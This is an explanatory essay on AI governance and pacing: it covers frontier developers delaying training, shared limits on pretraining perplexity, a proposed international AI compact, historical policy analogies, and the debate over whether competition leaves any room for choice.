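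The low figure for the pretraining delay would be wrong if the postponed model were itself the first dangerous one, because that model could then arrive the full six weeks later. Even so, a rival one month behind Anthropic would limit the delay for the world to one month. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That closeness makes the delay a substantial setback for Anthropic, but it also explains why the delay does so little to slow the technology.

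Lifland's estimate also covers only timing. If the extra six weeks prevent someone from stealing the model, the delay could be worth far more than two or three days of waiting.

Amodei also hopes for what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy good practices to compete for staff and customers. He says rival companies become much more interested in a practice when recruits tell them it is why they chose Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but objects that a company at the front also draws others into racing for more powerful models. It would support Amodei if a rival now postponed its own training and made a similar sacrifice, but praise from rivals would be very weak evidence.

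A limit shared by all developers would deal with the problem of rivals directly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that developers agree not to train models past a certain level until they can understand and monitor AI better. They could measure that level by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that such a limit would help but that companies could evade it. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly.

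### Choices in the coming year

Jurkovic (2026) argues in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* that superintelligence may arrive as early as 2028, so people should work on decisions that could slow AI development within 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic recommends first trying to persuade AI companies or California's government. The next option is to lobby Congress or the president, but only if there is an incident about ten times as serious as this year's security breach involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

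Decisions inside companies are probably the most open of these, but few outsiders can influence them. Outsiders can more easily influence California's legislature, which has passed two major bills on advanced AI, SB 1047 and SB 53. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor's views will matter more than his reasons for vetoing SB 1047. Neither bill would have made any company pause development. A bill that required a pause would meet much stronger opposition, and California's record of passing milder ones is limited evidence that it could pass.

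Jurkovic's ranking also depends heavily on the forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. If it is ten years away, slower work on federal law and international agreements has time to produce results.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement on AI called the Manchester Compact, ahead of Britain chairing the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims: that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; that developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; that independent experts can check developers' work; and that AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

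Many people already call the present a critical juncture, as Aguirre did in *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025). The Compact would be one only if governments' choices in 2027 mattered much more than their choices in the years before or after.

The first requirement is that the United States and China could both accept something substantial. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says that Britain needs both countries. According to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026), the American government announced in September that it would ask G20 members not to create new bodies to govern AI. But American policy leaves some room for cooperation. Amodei notes that the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, and has also advocated letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies.

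The Compact would also have to make at least one major developer do something it would not otherwise do. A general promise to report incidents would add little for American companies, because California already requires them to report serious ones. A promise to let foreign experts test unreleased models would add much more, particularly if Chinese companies made it too.

Finally, the commitments would have to outlast Britain's year in the chair. The G20 cannot force members to do anything, but Stan points out that governments cite its wording when they act at home, so this month's leaders' summit in Miami, the last before Britain takes over, is worth watching. If the leaders endorse the American position, Burnham will begin by trying to reverse an agreed text.

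Signatures alone will be weak evidence of success. Suppose the Compact has a 10 per cent chance of leading to real international checks on developers. Suppose also that the two governments would be 90 per cent likely to sign a statement of principles if they were heading for such checks, and 60 per cent likely if they were not. Their signatures would then raise the probability of real checks from 10 to only 14 per cent. Opening unreleased models to foreign evaluators within a year would be stronger evidence. If the governments were 40 per cent likely to do that when heading for real checks and 2 per cent likely otherwise, doing it would raise the probability from 10 to 69 per cent.

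If the draft standards that Britain's AI Security Institute has promised to publish before Miami include specific tests and deadlines, that will be an early sign that Britain is seeking more than principles. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. A British law could have been a backup if the talks failed, but in this order, failed talks might delay the law too.

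### Precedents in AI policy

Burnham hopes to follow Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crash, according to a Politico analysis summarised in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026). Brown's summit in April 2009 created a new body, the Financial Stability Board, but the board grew out of an existing forum, and the crash had already hurt every government taking part. Burnham is asking governments to act before a comparable disaster, and the United States opposes new bodies. The comparison also assumes that Brown's summit led to the stronger regulation, though governments facing failing banks might well have tightened the rules without it.

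*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), Michael Vermeer's report for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Nuclear controls rely on materials that inspectors can count and guard, whereas software is easy to copy. The comparison can help identify features of AI that would make a past approach hard to repeat, but it cannot show that the approach worked. For example, the NIH would probably have issued rules for genetic engineering without the Asilomar meeting.

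A common objection is that people choose cases that fit a conclusion they already hold. Someone who wants strict control can cite nuclear weapons, and someone who wants freedom to experiment can cite the Internet. People can easily do this even if they describe each case honestly. Suppose there are ten plausible precedents, each equally likely to favour strict regulation or to count against it. An advocate of strict regulation then has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least three that favour it, and an opponent has the same chance of finding at least three that count against it.

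The objection is strongest against single analogies in speeches. Vermeer's four cases ended in very different ways, which makes it harder to draw a single lesson from them. As with starting probabilities, a better safeguard is to set the criteria for similar cases before choosing them, such as the number of developers or the ease of inspection. RAND has also held a workshop on using history together with foresight, the study of possible futures. Foresight has the advantage that events may prove its claims about AI wrong within a few years.

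### Competition and choice

These decisions would matter less if competition determined what happens with AI anyway. President Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins" (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*). If he is right, any government or company that holds back will lose to one that does not.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reject what they call technological determinism, the view that superintelligence will transform society whatever organisations and regulators do. They find this view among many heads of AI companies and, more surprisingly, among some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slower progress in capabilities as the main protection. People with the opposite view treat today's institutions as fixed and want AI to fit them. Kapoor and colleagues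 think AI will transform society, but at a speed set mainly by how fast people and organisations change. For instance, even if AI quickly finds promising drugs, patients will still wait through years of clinical trials unless someone reforms the trials.

There is good evidence that adoption is slow where mistakes are dangerous. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* finds that adoption in such fields lags decades behind invention. One reason is that systems can fail in unexpected ways. For example, a tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

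But slow adoption does not prove that anyone has much choice. If habit, cost and fear of lawsuits would each slow hospitals down, the delay is overdetermined too, and removing one obstacle may achieve little. The argument is weakest inside AI companies, which in most places don't need a regulator's permission to use a new model to build the next one. Kapoor and colleagues reply that AI is improving much faster at tasks with easily checked answers than at open-ended research. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Jurkovic gives more weight to a November 2026 study in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, examined how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The two kinds of evidence are compatible, since AI can speed up human researchers a great deal before it can replace them.

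Amodei takes a position between these views. He writes that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", and rejects the idea that building AI is a roll of the dice with fixed odds. Yet he considers a pause infeasible, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not develop the technology first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China, resuming slowly if the talks failed. Lifland also accepts that competition limits what the United States can do alone, because making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead.

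Their disagreement is mostly about whether China would agree, which nobody has seriously tested. China's agreement matters less for measures that delay developers less. In Allan Dafoe's theory, competition constrains a country only when rivals can exploit its restraint. An audit that takes a developer a week gives China very little to exploit, so American states can require one whatever China does. A halt of several years would use up the American lead, which Amodei puts at 6 to 12 months at most, so the halt would probably last only if China stopped too.
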